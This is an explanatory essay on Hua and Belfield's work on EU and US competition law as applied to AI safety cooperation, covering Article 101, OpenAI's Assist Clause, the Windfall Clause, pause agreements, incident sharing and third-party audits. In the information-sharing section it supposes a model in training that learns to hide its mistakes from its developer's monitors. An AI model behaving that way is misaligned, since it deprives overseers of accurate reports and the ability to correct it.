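# Shin-Shin Hua on Competition Law and AI Governance

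## Hua's work and the law on agreements between competitors

Shin-Shin Hua is a competition lawyer who has written, mostly with Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, about how European competition law applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence. Competition law, called antitrust in the United States, protects rivalry between firms. Hua practised it in London at the international law firm Cleary Gottlieb Steen & Hamilton and then at the telecoms group BT, and while at BT held a research affiliation at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Hua's CSER profile also lists a law degree from Cambridge, an advanced master's in public international law from Leiden, and experience representing clients before the European Commission, which enforces competition law for the EU.

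In an earlier paper, *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020), Hua disputed the common argument that weapons which keep learning are unlawful because nobody can meaningfully control a system whose behaviour is hard to predict or explain. Hua replied that the law of armed conflict does not clearly require any minimum of human control, and that requiring a person to approve every attack might lead to more civilian deaths if machines came to follow the law better without that approval. Hua proposed asking instead whether a weapon will predictably comply with the law, and building in precautions so that it does. In the competition papers, Hua similarly starts with something a legal rule appears to forbid, reads the rule closely, and looks for safeguards that would make the thing lawful.

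Hua's main work on AI companies is *AI & Antitrust* (2021), a long article written with Belfield for the Yale Journal of Law & Technology. They took fourteen forms of cooperation that people in AI governance had proposed, tested each against the EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements, and advised on how to structure it. In August 2022 the pair published two short pieces in Verfassungsblog. *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* asks whether regulators could still enforce the law as AI advances, and *Compute and Antitrust* argues that computing power deserves more of regulators' attention. They brought a version of the second piece, under the same title, to a 2023 workshop on generative AI and law.

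Hua and Belfield disclose in a footnote to the 2021 article that their combined experience includes nine years of representing clients such as NVIDIA, Google, Samsung and Sony in competition and technology cases. The legal experience is evidently Hua's, since Belfield's background is in policy. They offer this as a credential, but it is also relevant because Google owns DeepMind, one of the developers whose cooperation they discuss, and NVIDIA designs chips of the kind that the compute papers concern.

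Hua and Belfield address a conflict between the aims of AI safety researchers and those of competition authorities. The researchers worry about a race to build transformative AI, Hua and Belfield's term for AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. The first groups to build it could gain extreme wealth and power, so each developer has a strong incentive to trade safety for speed. Researchers have therefore proposed that rival developers share information about accidents, set common standards, or even promise to help a competitor instead of racing it. Competition authorities, however, see rivals ceasing to compete as the main harm they exist to prevent.

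Hua and Belfield assume that upholding competition law and making the cooperation succeed are both desirable. They decline to say whether competition law as a whole hinders or furthers the aims of AI governance, or to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. (A year later they wrote that it could do either.) If rivalry between developers is itself a main source of danger, a law that preserves rivalry does harm that careful drafting cannot remove, but the same law is a safeguard if the main danger is that a handful of firms end up with too much power. The article also leaves out the EU's rules on abuse of dominance, mergers and state aid, so an agreement that passes its tests could still break one of those rules.

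### What Article 101 forbids

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between undertakings that restrict competition. A breach has several elements. To illustrate them, suppose two rival AI developers agree that neither will release its next model for six months, so that both can test for dangerous behaviour.

Each party must be an undertaking, which means any person or body that offers goods or services on a market. A non-profit counts as one if private firms provide the same thing or could do so. Hua and Belfield think EU law would probably treat even the Partnership on AI as an undertaking. The Partnership is a non-profit whose members include the leading Western technology companies as well as charities and academic groups, so two developers could not avoid the law by having such a body run their pact. The undertakings must also be independent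 of one another. An arrangement between Google and its subsidiary DeepMind is internal to one corporate group, but the same arrangement between DeepMind and OpenAI is a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors. Authorities generally treat horizontal agreements as the more serious kind.

There must then be an agreement, a decision by an association of undertakings, or a concerted practice. To find an agreement, authorities look for a meeting of minds on how the firms will behave, with or without a signed document. They have found one in gentlemen's agreements, simple understandings and protocols. A concerted practice is looser and covers firms that, in the words of the EU's Court of Justice, "knowingly substitute practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". If two chief executives assure each other over dinner that they will both wait, and then both wait,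 that would probably count as a concerted practice.

The agreement must be capable of affecting trade between EU member states, which is rarely in doubt for companies that sell the same model across the continent. If its effects stayed within the United Kingdom, the British authority would apply a nearly identical domestic rule, the Chapter I prohibition.

Most of the argument is over the next requirement, that the agreement must have the restriction of competition as its object or effect. An agreement restricts competition by object when it is harmful enough by nature that there is no need to study its effects. Hua and Belfield's examples are price fixing, limits on output or sales, paying competitors to delay the launch of a rival product, and exchanges of information that reduce uncertainty about what a competitor will do. Where the object is unclear, the authority has to show that the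 agreement has harmful effects, which takes a fuller study of the market. The six-month delay looks like an output limit. The parties would say that its object is safety, and the outcome might depend on how the agreement defines the testing, whether it ends when the testing ends, and whether it covers anything else.

Finally, the effect on competition must be appreciable, meaning more than trivial. Judging this may require the authority to define the relevant market, which is difficult for AI. The standard method is to ask whether a hypothetical permanent price rise of 5 to 10% would lead so many customers to switch to substitutes that the rise would be unprofitable. If it would, those substitutes belong in the same market. An authority cannot apply this test to a model that is still in the laboratory and has no price or customers. This difficulty will not always prevent a finding of breach,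 because the Court of Justice has held that an authority can sometimes establish one without defining the market.

None of these elements requires the parties to have carried out their agreement. Hua and Belfield cite a cartel case to show that an agreement counts even if the parties never implement it, and they note that partial and conditional deals made on the way to a final text can count too. Article 101 protects the uncertainty about rivals' plans that makes competitors try harder, and a promise removes that uncertainty as soon as it is given. If the promise restricts competition by object, the authority need not wait for effects, so the breach is complete once the parties agree. Carrying out the agreement may be a further breach or part of a single continuing one.

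This matters for safety proposals because several ask companies to commit now to something they would do only if AI became far more capable, so lawyers have to consider whether the commitment is legal before that happens. The best-known example is OpenAI's Assist Clause, its 2018 pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that nears advanced AI first.

### The exemption, and who has to prove it

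An agreement that falls under Article 101(1) may still be lawful under Article 101(3), which exempts beneficial agreements that meet four conditions. The companies must prove each condition with "convincing arguments and evidence".

The agreement has to improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. The parties must show specifically what the gain is, how the agreement produces it, how likely and how large it is, and when it will arrive. Hua and Belfield think firms have the strongest case here when they combine complementary strengths, such as different research skills. The restriction also has to be indispensable, so the exemption fails if a realistic and less restrictive alternative would bring the same safety benefit. The developers in the example would therefore have to explain why each could not simply test its own model for six months. They would probably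 answer that neither dares to wait alone, which is the race that safety researchers describe, but they would have to prove it.

Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit, which Hua and Belfield read to mean that ethical or safety improvements should outweigh harms such as higher prices or lower output. The agreement must also leave real competition in place, either from existing rivals or from newcomers who could enter on a significant scale. An agreement between two developers out of ten might meet this condition, but one among all the leading developers, which would be needed to stop a race, is much less likely to.

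The Article 101(3) exemption as a whole is suited to benefits that a company can measure and pass on to its customers. Avoiding a catastrophe benefits everybody, and experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Hua and Belfield mention in a footnote that sustainability concerns are already putting pressure on competition law's focus on consumers rather than society. They also see a possible precedent in the Commission's notice of April 2020, which let firms cooperate in otherwise doubtful ways to keep essential goods in supply during the COVID-19 pandemic. They suggest it might encourage a more flexible reading of Article 101(3), but the notice gives only weak support for this because it dealt with shortages that everyone could see.

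Companies do not always have to argue their case individually, because an agreement is automatically valid if it meets the conditions of a block exemption, a regulation that exempts a whole category of agreements. The texts that governed this in 2021 have since changed. The European Commission (2023) adopted revised block exemptions for research and development and for specialisation agreements on 1 June 2023, and they took effect on 1 July. The Commission also replaced its 2011 guidance on horizontal agreements with the *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023). It published them in the EU's Official Journal on 21 July 2023, according to European Sources Online. Lexgo's *Horizontal Guidelines 2023* mentions a two-year transition period, which has now ended.

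The treaty article, the four conditions and the burden of proof have not changed since the 2021 analysis. Nor has the Commission's general attitude. In its answers to common questions, which the Flemish enterprise agency reprinted as VLAIO's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations*, the Commission still praises cooperation between competitors as a way to share risk, pool know-how and speed up innovation, in nearly the words that Hua and Belfield quoted from the older text. But their practical advice on joint research and technical standards relied on the old guidelines, so a company should check it against the new ones before using it. Wolters Kluwer's *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules* notes that the Commission also wanted to give more guidance on sustainability initiatives. That may help cooperation on AI safety, where much of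 the benefit also goes to people who never bought the product.

### Reach and penalties

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, but EU competition law can still apply to them. Under the qualified effects doctrine, the Commission can act against conduct anywhere in the world if it has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU. The Commission can also act where the parties implement an agreement in the EU, wherever they made it, and it can hold a foreign parent company liable for what its EU subsidiary did. It could therefore act against an agreement made in San Francisco between two companies with European customers.

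The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover for an intentional or negligent breach. A developer with worldwide revenue of €50 billion would face a maximum fine of €5 billion, even if little of that revenue came from Europe. If the developer then defied an order to stop, the Commission could add up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €6.8 million, for each day of delay.

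Hua and Belfield think it is too simple to suppose that a rich developer might decide preventing a disaster is worth the fine. The Commission can order the conduct to end, sometimes with interim measures while it is still investigating, and injured parties can sue for damages in national courts. An agreement that breaches competition law is also void. This may be the most serious consequence for safety, because a binding commitment is meant to let the other side rely on it, and no court will enforce a void one.

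The parties should not count on secrecy either. A competitor who has fallen behind may complain, perhaps after sitting in on the early talks, and Hua and Belfield say that powerful complainants drove the Google and Microsoft cases. Those cases need some care as evidence, though, because the largest fine Hua and Belfield cite, €4.3 billion against Google in 2018 over its Android system, was for abuse of dominance by a single firm. It shows that the Commission is willing to punish a technology company heavily, but it is weak evidence of how the Commission would treat rivals who had agreed to be careful.

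### American law beside it

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American counterpart of Article 101(1), prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or customers, or restrict output are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering whether they had any benefits. Courts judge other agreements with a plausible efficiency justification under the rule of reason, weighing their anticompetitive effects against their procompetitive benefits.

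Hua and Belfield say very little more than this about American law. They quote Section 1 in their introduction, liken the rule of reason to Article 101(3) in one paragraph, and predict that cooperation which raises concerns in the EU "is likely to raise similar concerns in the US or beyond". Their support for the prediction is thin. They point out that authorities in South Korea, Russia, Brazil and Turkey opened cases like the EU's against Microsoft and Google, but none of these cases was American, and they concerned the conduct of one powerful firm, not agreements between rivals.

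AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could coordinate a slowdown of development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The request suggests that they are not sure the law permits such coordination. The Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also doubts the companies' sincerity.

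*The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes an antitrust action of 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development. ChatGPT wrote the post, so its legal assessment deserves little weight, but it links to a report in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The post describes the legal theory one would expect from Hua and Belfield's account, that an agreement to limit technical progress works like a limit on output.

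The prediction looks right for agreements to slow down, though it may be too mild, because American law may be the stricter of the two on safety justifications. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts from November by the American business lobby, one contributor objected to any balancing of competitive harm against benefits unrelated to competition, and argued that the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision may rule it out. In that 1978 case, a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering is dangerous, and the Court rejected that justification. Hua and Belfield, by contrast, count safety improvements as benefits under Article 101(3). They hold that even a restriction by object could in theory qualify for exemption, whereas US law allows no such justification for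 a per se violation. Article 101(3) therefore resembles the rule of reason only loosely on the point that matters most for safety agreements, and a developer could follow Hua and Belfield's advice and satisfy the Commission but still lose in an American court.

Narrower kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk in the United States. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey resisted a formal exemption, and several thought ordinary antitrust analysis could handle legitimate safety work, with one suggesting that a standard-setting body be used. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also maintains that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. By contrast, Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a proposed bill meant to stop antitrust law from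 deterring legitimate collaboration on AI security risks. These commentators disagree more about whether companies can tell in advance what the law forbids than about what it forbids.

Companies currently have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department, which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued guidelines in 2000 explaining how they analysed such collaborations. They withdrew them on 11 December 2024 (Cadwalader, *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment*, 2026). They said the guidelines no longer reflected developments in case law (Mondaq, *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*). They issued no replacement and simply encouraged businesses to read the statutes and case law (Winston & Strawn, *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*). The agencies had already withdrawn health-care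 policy statements that had created safe harbours for certain exchanges of information (DLA Piper, 2026).

On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC, under new leadership, opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines, with comments due by 24 April. The FTC announcement invites views on algorithmic pricing, joint licensing, labour collaborations, and information and data sharing. Its list of examples does not include AI safety, though information sharing is closely related. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies in July as still updating the text, and in November contributors to the Chamber's other survey were still asking for guidance. Some of them pointed out that a developer can, without waiting for that guidance, describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, or ask the FTC for an advisory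 opinion. One added that the replies should be prompt.

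## The Assist Clause and the Windfall Clause under EU law

OpenAI published the Assist Clause in April 2018 as part of its Charter, a statement of its principles. The company feared that the last stage of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would leave no time for safety precautions. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, and would typically act once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

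It is unclear how seriously OpenAI still takes the promise. The company published new principles in April 2026, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, since the new document does not mention doing so. But the document does not withdraw the clause, and the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained it in June. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote only that the company expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before going further. The clause is still a useful test case because any arrangement in which one developer slows down for another raises much the same legal questions.

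### Is the pledge an agreement?

Hua and Belfield first ask whether the pledge itself breaks Article 101(1), and then whether carrying it out does. A pledge that a company makes on its own falls outside the rule, and OpenAI's seems to be one. But if its competitors published Assist Clauses too, the Commission might see the announcements as a way of reaching a common understanding about future competition.

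The article cites the Commission's 2016 Container Shipping case, in which shipping lines had publicly announced future price rises. The Commission was concerned that the lines were signalling their plans to one another, even without direct contact. The main text treats this as a ruling, although a footnote correctly describes it as a preliminary view. The Commission closed the case without finding a breach, after the lines promised to change how they announced prices. A competitor also learns much more about the next few months from a price announcement than from a conditional promise with no date. The case suggests that matching pledges carry some risk, but probably not a large one unless there is other evidence of coordination.

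A phone call could be that evidence, so Hua and Belfield advise any company with an Assist Clause not to contact competitors to persuade them to adopt one. A developer may still read OpenAI's clause and independently decide to copy it, because Article 101 allows companies to adapt to what they expect their competitors to do. This is sensible legal advice, but it keeps the company keenest to spread the pledge from asking others to make it, and in a race with several contenders the pledge does little good unless most of them do.

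### Carrying it out

An appendix to the article lists thirteen ways for a competitor to carry out the Assist Clause. The competitor could work with the leading developer, for example by selling all or part of its business to that developer, forming a joint venture, letting the developer hire its researchers, or providing computing power. Alternatively, it could slow its work, move to safety research or ordinary products, or put researchers on paid leave.

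Article 101 does not apply if a competitor slows down or changes direction independently. It could apply if the competitor privately discusses with the leader when or how it will slow down. In that case, moving researchers to safety work is easier to defend than having them stop work, because safety research may produce a benefit to weigh against the lost competition. That benefit would have to arise in transformative AI (TAI) itself, not in another product, because authorities assess each product market separately.

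Joint research with the leader plainly involves an agreement, which the block exemption for research and development might cover. Suppose that TAI develops gradually out of existing AI products. The leader has 30% of that existing market, Rival A has 18%, Rival B has 12% and a small developer, C, has 4%, while many other firms share the rest. Where the parties already compete, the exemption requires that their combined share not exceed 25%, both of licensing income from the existing technology and of sales of products that use it. The leader's combined share would be 48% with A and 34% with C, so neither arrangement qualifies. No other helper would change this, because the leader exceeds the limit by itself.

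A laboratory that was closest to TAI but sold very little might qualify for the exemption. With a 10% share, it could accept help from a developer with 12%, because their combined share would be below the 25% limit. If TAI created a new kind of demand, existing shares would matter less, and the exemption could last for the research period and seven years after the product's launch. But the agreement must not limit output or sales, or eliminate effective competition in innovation. The promise to "stop competing" could break the first condition if it meant withholding products from sale. Hua and Belfield applied the 2010 version of the exemption, but the 2023 version keeps the 25% limit.

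Outside the block exemption, the parties have to assess their agreement individually. Hua and Belfield think concerns could arise once the parties' combined share reaches roughly 40 to 50%. The leader's deal with A, at 48%, is in that range, while its deal with C is below it. They support the range with a decision that found British Airways dominant with 39.7% of a market. That case concerned a single firm's power, so the figure is only a rough guide for agreements. The authority would also ask whether the parties were each other's closest competitors, how strong the remaining firms were, and whether anyone new could enter. Hua and Belfield doubt that new entry is realistic, given the likely cost of developing TAI.

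Cooperation is most likely to be a problem when both parties could have built TAI independently, they are close to launching it, and no other firm can keep up. If C could never have finished alone, its help does little to reduce competition and may add useful skills. If A is a year behind the leader, its withdrawal may remove the only serious challenger, but it would also do the most to reduce the pressure to rush. Hua and Belfield advise cooperating as early as possible, but OpenAI's clause typically takes effect only in the last two years of development. To follow the advice, OpenAI would have to rewrite the trigger and choose a partner before it was clear who would lead.

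The pledge and its implementation can also form what EU lawyers call a single and continuous infringement. Suppose three developers agree in 2027 to adopt matching clauses, and in 2033 one of them closes its TAI programme and sends its researchers to the leader. The Commission could treat all of this as one breach if three conditions held:

- The developers shared an overall plan with a common objective.
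- Each intended to contribute to it by its own conduct.
- Each knew what the others were doing, or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk.

A written pledge would make the common plan easy to prove. The fine could then reflect the whole six years, and each company could be liable for what the others did while it took part. The five-year limit on penalties would not start until the infringement ended, so the Commission could still punish the 2027 agreement in 2036. Hua and Belfield expect one combined fine to be higher than several separate ones, and the exposure to damages claims to be wider. They suggest letting each developer carry out the plan in its own way, without discussing its method with the others. That lowers the legal risk, but a developer that does not know what the others will do has less reason to slow down.

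### Can the parties rely on safety?

The Commission has accepted safety as a benefit under Article 101(3). In 1994 it exempted a joint venture between the glassmakers Asahi and Saint-Gobain partly because the new car glass they were developing would make driving safer. If OpenAI and a leading developer combined their skills and produced a better-tested AI system, they could make a similar argument.

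The Assist Clause is mainly supposed to improve safety by removing the pressure to rush. The parties would have to prove that racing makes AI more dangerous and that their agreement would reduce the danger. Hua and Belfield point out that competition authorities normally start from the view that rivalry gives consumers better products, including safer ones. The parties would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as closer monitoring or auditing, would not work as well.

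The parties would have more evidence now than in 2021. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI as saying that even a responsible laboratory comes under pressure when others cut corners to catch up. These statements are good evidence that people inside the companies think the race is harmful, but they do not show how much safer a particular system would be if one competitor withdrew, which the parties would also have to prove.

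Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They were arguing for limits on superintelligence, but a Commission official could quote the same sentence against an agreement to stop competing.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements make it somewhat easier to take benefits to society into account. Under their chapter on sustainability agreements, "collective benefits", which reach people outside the market, count if consumers in the market substantially overlap with the people who benefit. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air. People who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton probably do not live where farmers grow it, so a local improvement there would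 not count. Users of an AI system would benefit from avoiding a global catastrophe, so the overlap should be easy to show.

The chapter's examples of sustainability aims include tackling climate change and upholding human rights. They do not include AI safety, but the list is open. The larger difficulty is that the parties still need evidence that the benefit is likely and that consumers' share of it makes up for the harm they suffer. The chapter helps the parties show who benefits from a slower race, but it does not make it easier to prove that the race is dangerous.

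The last condition of Article 101(3) creates what Hua and Belfield call a catch-22. An agreement is more likely to be lawful if more competitors stay in the race, but then it does less to slow the race. In the example above, a deal between the leader and A may be lawful if B is still a serious contender, but the leader would then still be racing B. If B is not a serious contender, the deal may end the race but is probably unlawful.

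Hua and Belfield recommend that companies act alone where they can, and otherwise cooperate early, leave enough viable competitors, and rely on cost savings, which are easier to measure than safety. A company that followed this advice could carry out little of the Assist Clause. It could stop competing by itself, but it could hardly assist the leader without an agreement, which OpenAI's Charter provides for. Stopping might be enough if only two developers were in contention, since Article 101 does not prevent one of them from giving up, but if there were five, the other four would keep competing.

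Relying on cost savings is also awkward, because free computing power that speeds up the leader's research makes the world safer only if the leader uses its larger lead to be more careful. The appendix treats this computing power as a possible benefit to set against the lost competition, which may help in a legal argument. The authors accept that preserving competition contradicts the clause's main objective, and they recommend specialist legal advice for late-stage cases. Their general conclusion that competition law should not be an insurmountable obstacle is therefore least convincing for the proposal they analyse at greatest length.

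### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in a 2020 report, is easier to reconcile with competition law. An AI company would promise to give away part of its earnings above a threshold such as $1 trillion in profit or 1% of the world's economic output. It could make this promise in a contract with a trust that would distribute the money. As long as the trust did not offer goods or services on a market, it would not be an undertaking, so the contract would fall outside Article 101(1).

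Problems could arise if each company refused to sign unless its competitors signed too, a side deal that Hua and Belfield call an "agreement to agree". Giving money away does not restrict competition, but companies might hold back sales or innovation to stay below the threshold.

The strength of that incentive depends on the clause's design. If a company had to give away 10% of all its profit once it passed $1 trillion, it would keep about $900 billion with a profit just above the threshold. It would do better to stop just below, unless it could reach about $1.11 trillion. If the 10% applied only to the excess, a company that made $1.1 trillion would pay $10 billion and keep $1.09 trillion, so it would always keep more by earning more. Proponents prefer this second design, a tiered levy. The threshold might still deter companies, because crossing it could attract regulators or drive investors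 to competitors that had not signed.

Hua and Belfield rate the overall risk as low. They think the agreement is unlikely to restrict competition by object, so the Commission would have to show that companies were likely to compete less because of it. That would be hard to show with evidence about incentives alone. In the European Night Services case, the General Court rejected a finding about a joint venture's effects because the Commission had given no real evidence for it. Their rating seems right, at least for a tiered levy. They would still prefer companies to drop the side deal, but they leave open whether any company would sign without one.

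### Agreements to pause or slow down

AI companies now talk more about slowing down together than about stepping aside for a leader. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing development. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it might lose ground to less cautious competitors. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

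Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recounts that Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. By the reasoning of the Container Shipping case, this statement is closer to an invitation than OpenAI's clause, because OpenAI did not make its pledge conditional on anyone else's. A public statement with no dates or terms is still far from an agreement. The risk would be much greater if a competitor publicly accepted the offer and the two began to settle terms.

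Hua and Belfield think that norms prohibiting the release of dangerous research or products could restrict competition by object and would be difficult to exempt. This is the closest their article comes to analysing an industry-wide pause. An agreement to stop developing frontier models would probably face at least as much difficulty.

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, reaches a similar view under American law by comparing versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers then pause similar models until the problem is under control. If each developer decides for itself, there is little antitrust risk. A formal agreement among them might be illegal per se as a limit on output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend,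 though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. Felstead's main point is that commitments, notification duties, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective but also help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed.

Felstead also analyses the Assist Clause under the Sherman Act and distinguishes its two halves. OpenAI might unilaterally stop competing, but assisting another project would presumably require that project's consent. Hua and Belfield drew much the same distinction under EU law five years earlier, but neither of Felstead's 2026 articles names them. The resemblance independently supports their reasoning to some extent, but it does not show that they influenced the American debate.

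Most of the proposed remedies are American. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes Anthropic's 2024 request for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. In the March 2026 article, Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow time-limited output restrictions tied to specific dangers. The Act protects joint research from per se condemnation but excludes agreements that restrict output. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would create a narrow exemption for sharing threat information. It would therefore probably not cover a pause.

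Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" safety cooperation (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). In Europe, the difference between enabling a pause and ordering one could be decisive. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), American exporters argued that a US statute exempted their export association from antitrust law. The Court of Justice held that European competition law still applied, because the statute allowed them to form a cartel but did not require it. An American exemption for a voluntary pause would likewise not protect developers with European customers. They would have a much better defence if a government ordered them to stop. But Curi and colleagues reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September because, he said, China would not join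 one.

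## Sharing safety information, outside audits and common standards

Hua and Belfield examine twelve other forms of cooperation, which developers could adopt now. Most appear in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report that Belfield helped to write. Few require a company to slow down. The legal risk usually comes from what competitors learn about each other while cooperating, or from how they set a standard that affects everyone else.

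### What makes information risky

Exchanging information can break Article 101(1) if it makes competitors less uncertain about what the others will do. They can use the information to predict and adapt to each other's moves, or to check that members of a cartel are keeping to its terms. Competition authorities worry about non-public information on prices, costs, capacity, customers, product plans and research. Research is the most sensitive subject when companies compete mainly on technology, as AI developers do.

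Sharing information carries the most risk when the information is non-public, recent, specific to one company and about future plans, and when the companies sharing it hold a large part of the market. The Commission generally treats data more than a year old as historic, though Hua and Belfield expect AI information to become outdated much faster. They suggest a threshold of 10% combined market share, so two developers with 5% and 4% would fall below it. That would not protect them if the exchange restricted competition by object. The Court of Justice confirmed in a 2024 case about Portuguese banks that an exchange about future conduct can be a restriction by object even without a wider cartel.

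Safety information often has all of these features. Suppose a developer finds that a model in training has learned to hide its mistakes from the company's monitors. A full report to competitors would describe the training method and the size of the run, and might hint at the release date. A report limited to the behaviour and a way of detecting it would reveal much less, but competitors might be unable to tell whether their own training will cause the same problem. Hua and Belfield acknowledge this conflict. Incident reports are probably worth sharing only while they are recent, and inspecting one company requires details of its work that averaging would remove.

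| Form of cooperation | Main legal risk | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual monitoring | A competitor sees research plans and technology | Use an independent auditor |
| Red-teaming | Testers reveal how their own systems work | Limit details to a separate "clean team" |
| Incident sharing | A recent failure shows what a developer is building | Publish it, or pool reports anonymously |
| Compute accounting | Competitors learn a major cost | Let a third party combine the figures |
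| Advance "heads-up" | It reveals future plans and may lead to an agreed delay | Seek independent review instead |
| Staff secondments | Staff carry secrets between companies | Restrict their role, or send a third party's staff |
| Third-party audits | The auditor passes on secrets or turns some developers away | Keep it independent and open to all |
| Bias and safety bounties | A competitor reveals its methods when reporting a flaw | Report only what is needed |
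| Secure-enclave agreements, benchmarks and audit trails | Some companies cannot help set or use the standard | Open the process and the result |
| Publication and release norms | A ban on release limits output | Keep guidance voluntary |

Mutual monitoring, in which one developer inspects another's work, is attractive as a safety measure because competitors have the skills to do it and want proof that nobody is cutting corners. But it is hard to exempt under Article 101(3), because any restriction of competition must be indispensable and a research institute could often do the same inspection. If only competitors have the expertise, Hua and Belfield would let them share the minimum information necessary, under contracts that forbid any other use.

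They are less worried about red-teaming, in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses in a system. The companies can keep the risk manageable without a third party if the attackers reveal only as much about their own technology as is needed to fix the weaknesses. Felstead notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already released, possibly because they feared scrutiny from regulators. The choice fits the test above, since anyone could already study how a released model behaves.

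Compute accounting means reporting how much computing power a major project used. Publishing only a combined total is the natural way to keep each developer's figure private, but it works less well when there are few developers. If three developers used 100, 150 and 250 units and an auditor published the total of 500, the developer that used 100 would know that the other two had used 400 between them. With only two developers, each could work out the other's figure exactly.

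A secondment sends an engineer to work inside a competitor, which almost guarantees that both companies learn something sensitive. It can still be lawful as an ancillary restraint, meaning a restriction that is necessary to a legitimate agreement, such as a lawful joint research project. The secondment must be directly related and proportionate to that agreement, and it is not enough that the project would be harder without it. Hua and Belfield recommend training secondees in competition law and keeping them away from commercial teams, but they doubt that any rule can stop all leaks between people who work together every day.

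Bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, are much safer under competition law because most bounty hunters do not compete with the developer and could not soon start. If a hunter is a competitor, the risk is that it may disclose information about its own systems when it explains how it found the flaw.

### Why an advance "heads-up" is the most dangerous

Under this proposal, a developer would tell competitors about research or a product before release, so that they could point out dangers. OpenAI wanted better communication of this kind after it released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019. It had been unable to learn how far other laboratories had got with similar models, which made it harder to judge whether withholding GPT-2 would do any good. But Article 101 is meant to keep companies unsure how soon a competitor will have a similar product.

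Suppose developer A tells developer B, a competitor, that in three weeks it will release a model that excels at finding software flaws. B replies that criminals could use it, and they agree to delay the release by six weeks. A competition authority could treat this agreement as a restriction by object, even if B's concern was sincere. If A released the model on time instead, there would be no agreement to delay, but B would still have received sensitive information about A's plans.

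Hua and Belfield advise companies seeking an exemption to argue that the warnings prevent misuse, since greater trust between laboratories is too speculative a benefit. The companies would still have to prove that the warnings made misuse less likely. Sending the material to an independent body that reviews it against published criteria would be safer. That body would probably have to limit itself to advice, because requiring its approval for every release would raise the problem of restricting output again.

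### Independent auditors and the arrangements of 2026

The remedy Hua and Belfield recommend most often is an independent third-party auditor. The auditor sees the developers' secrets but reports only conclusions, or combined or anonymized data. The developers may pay for the audits as long as they do not control them.

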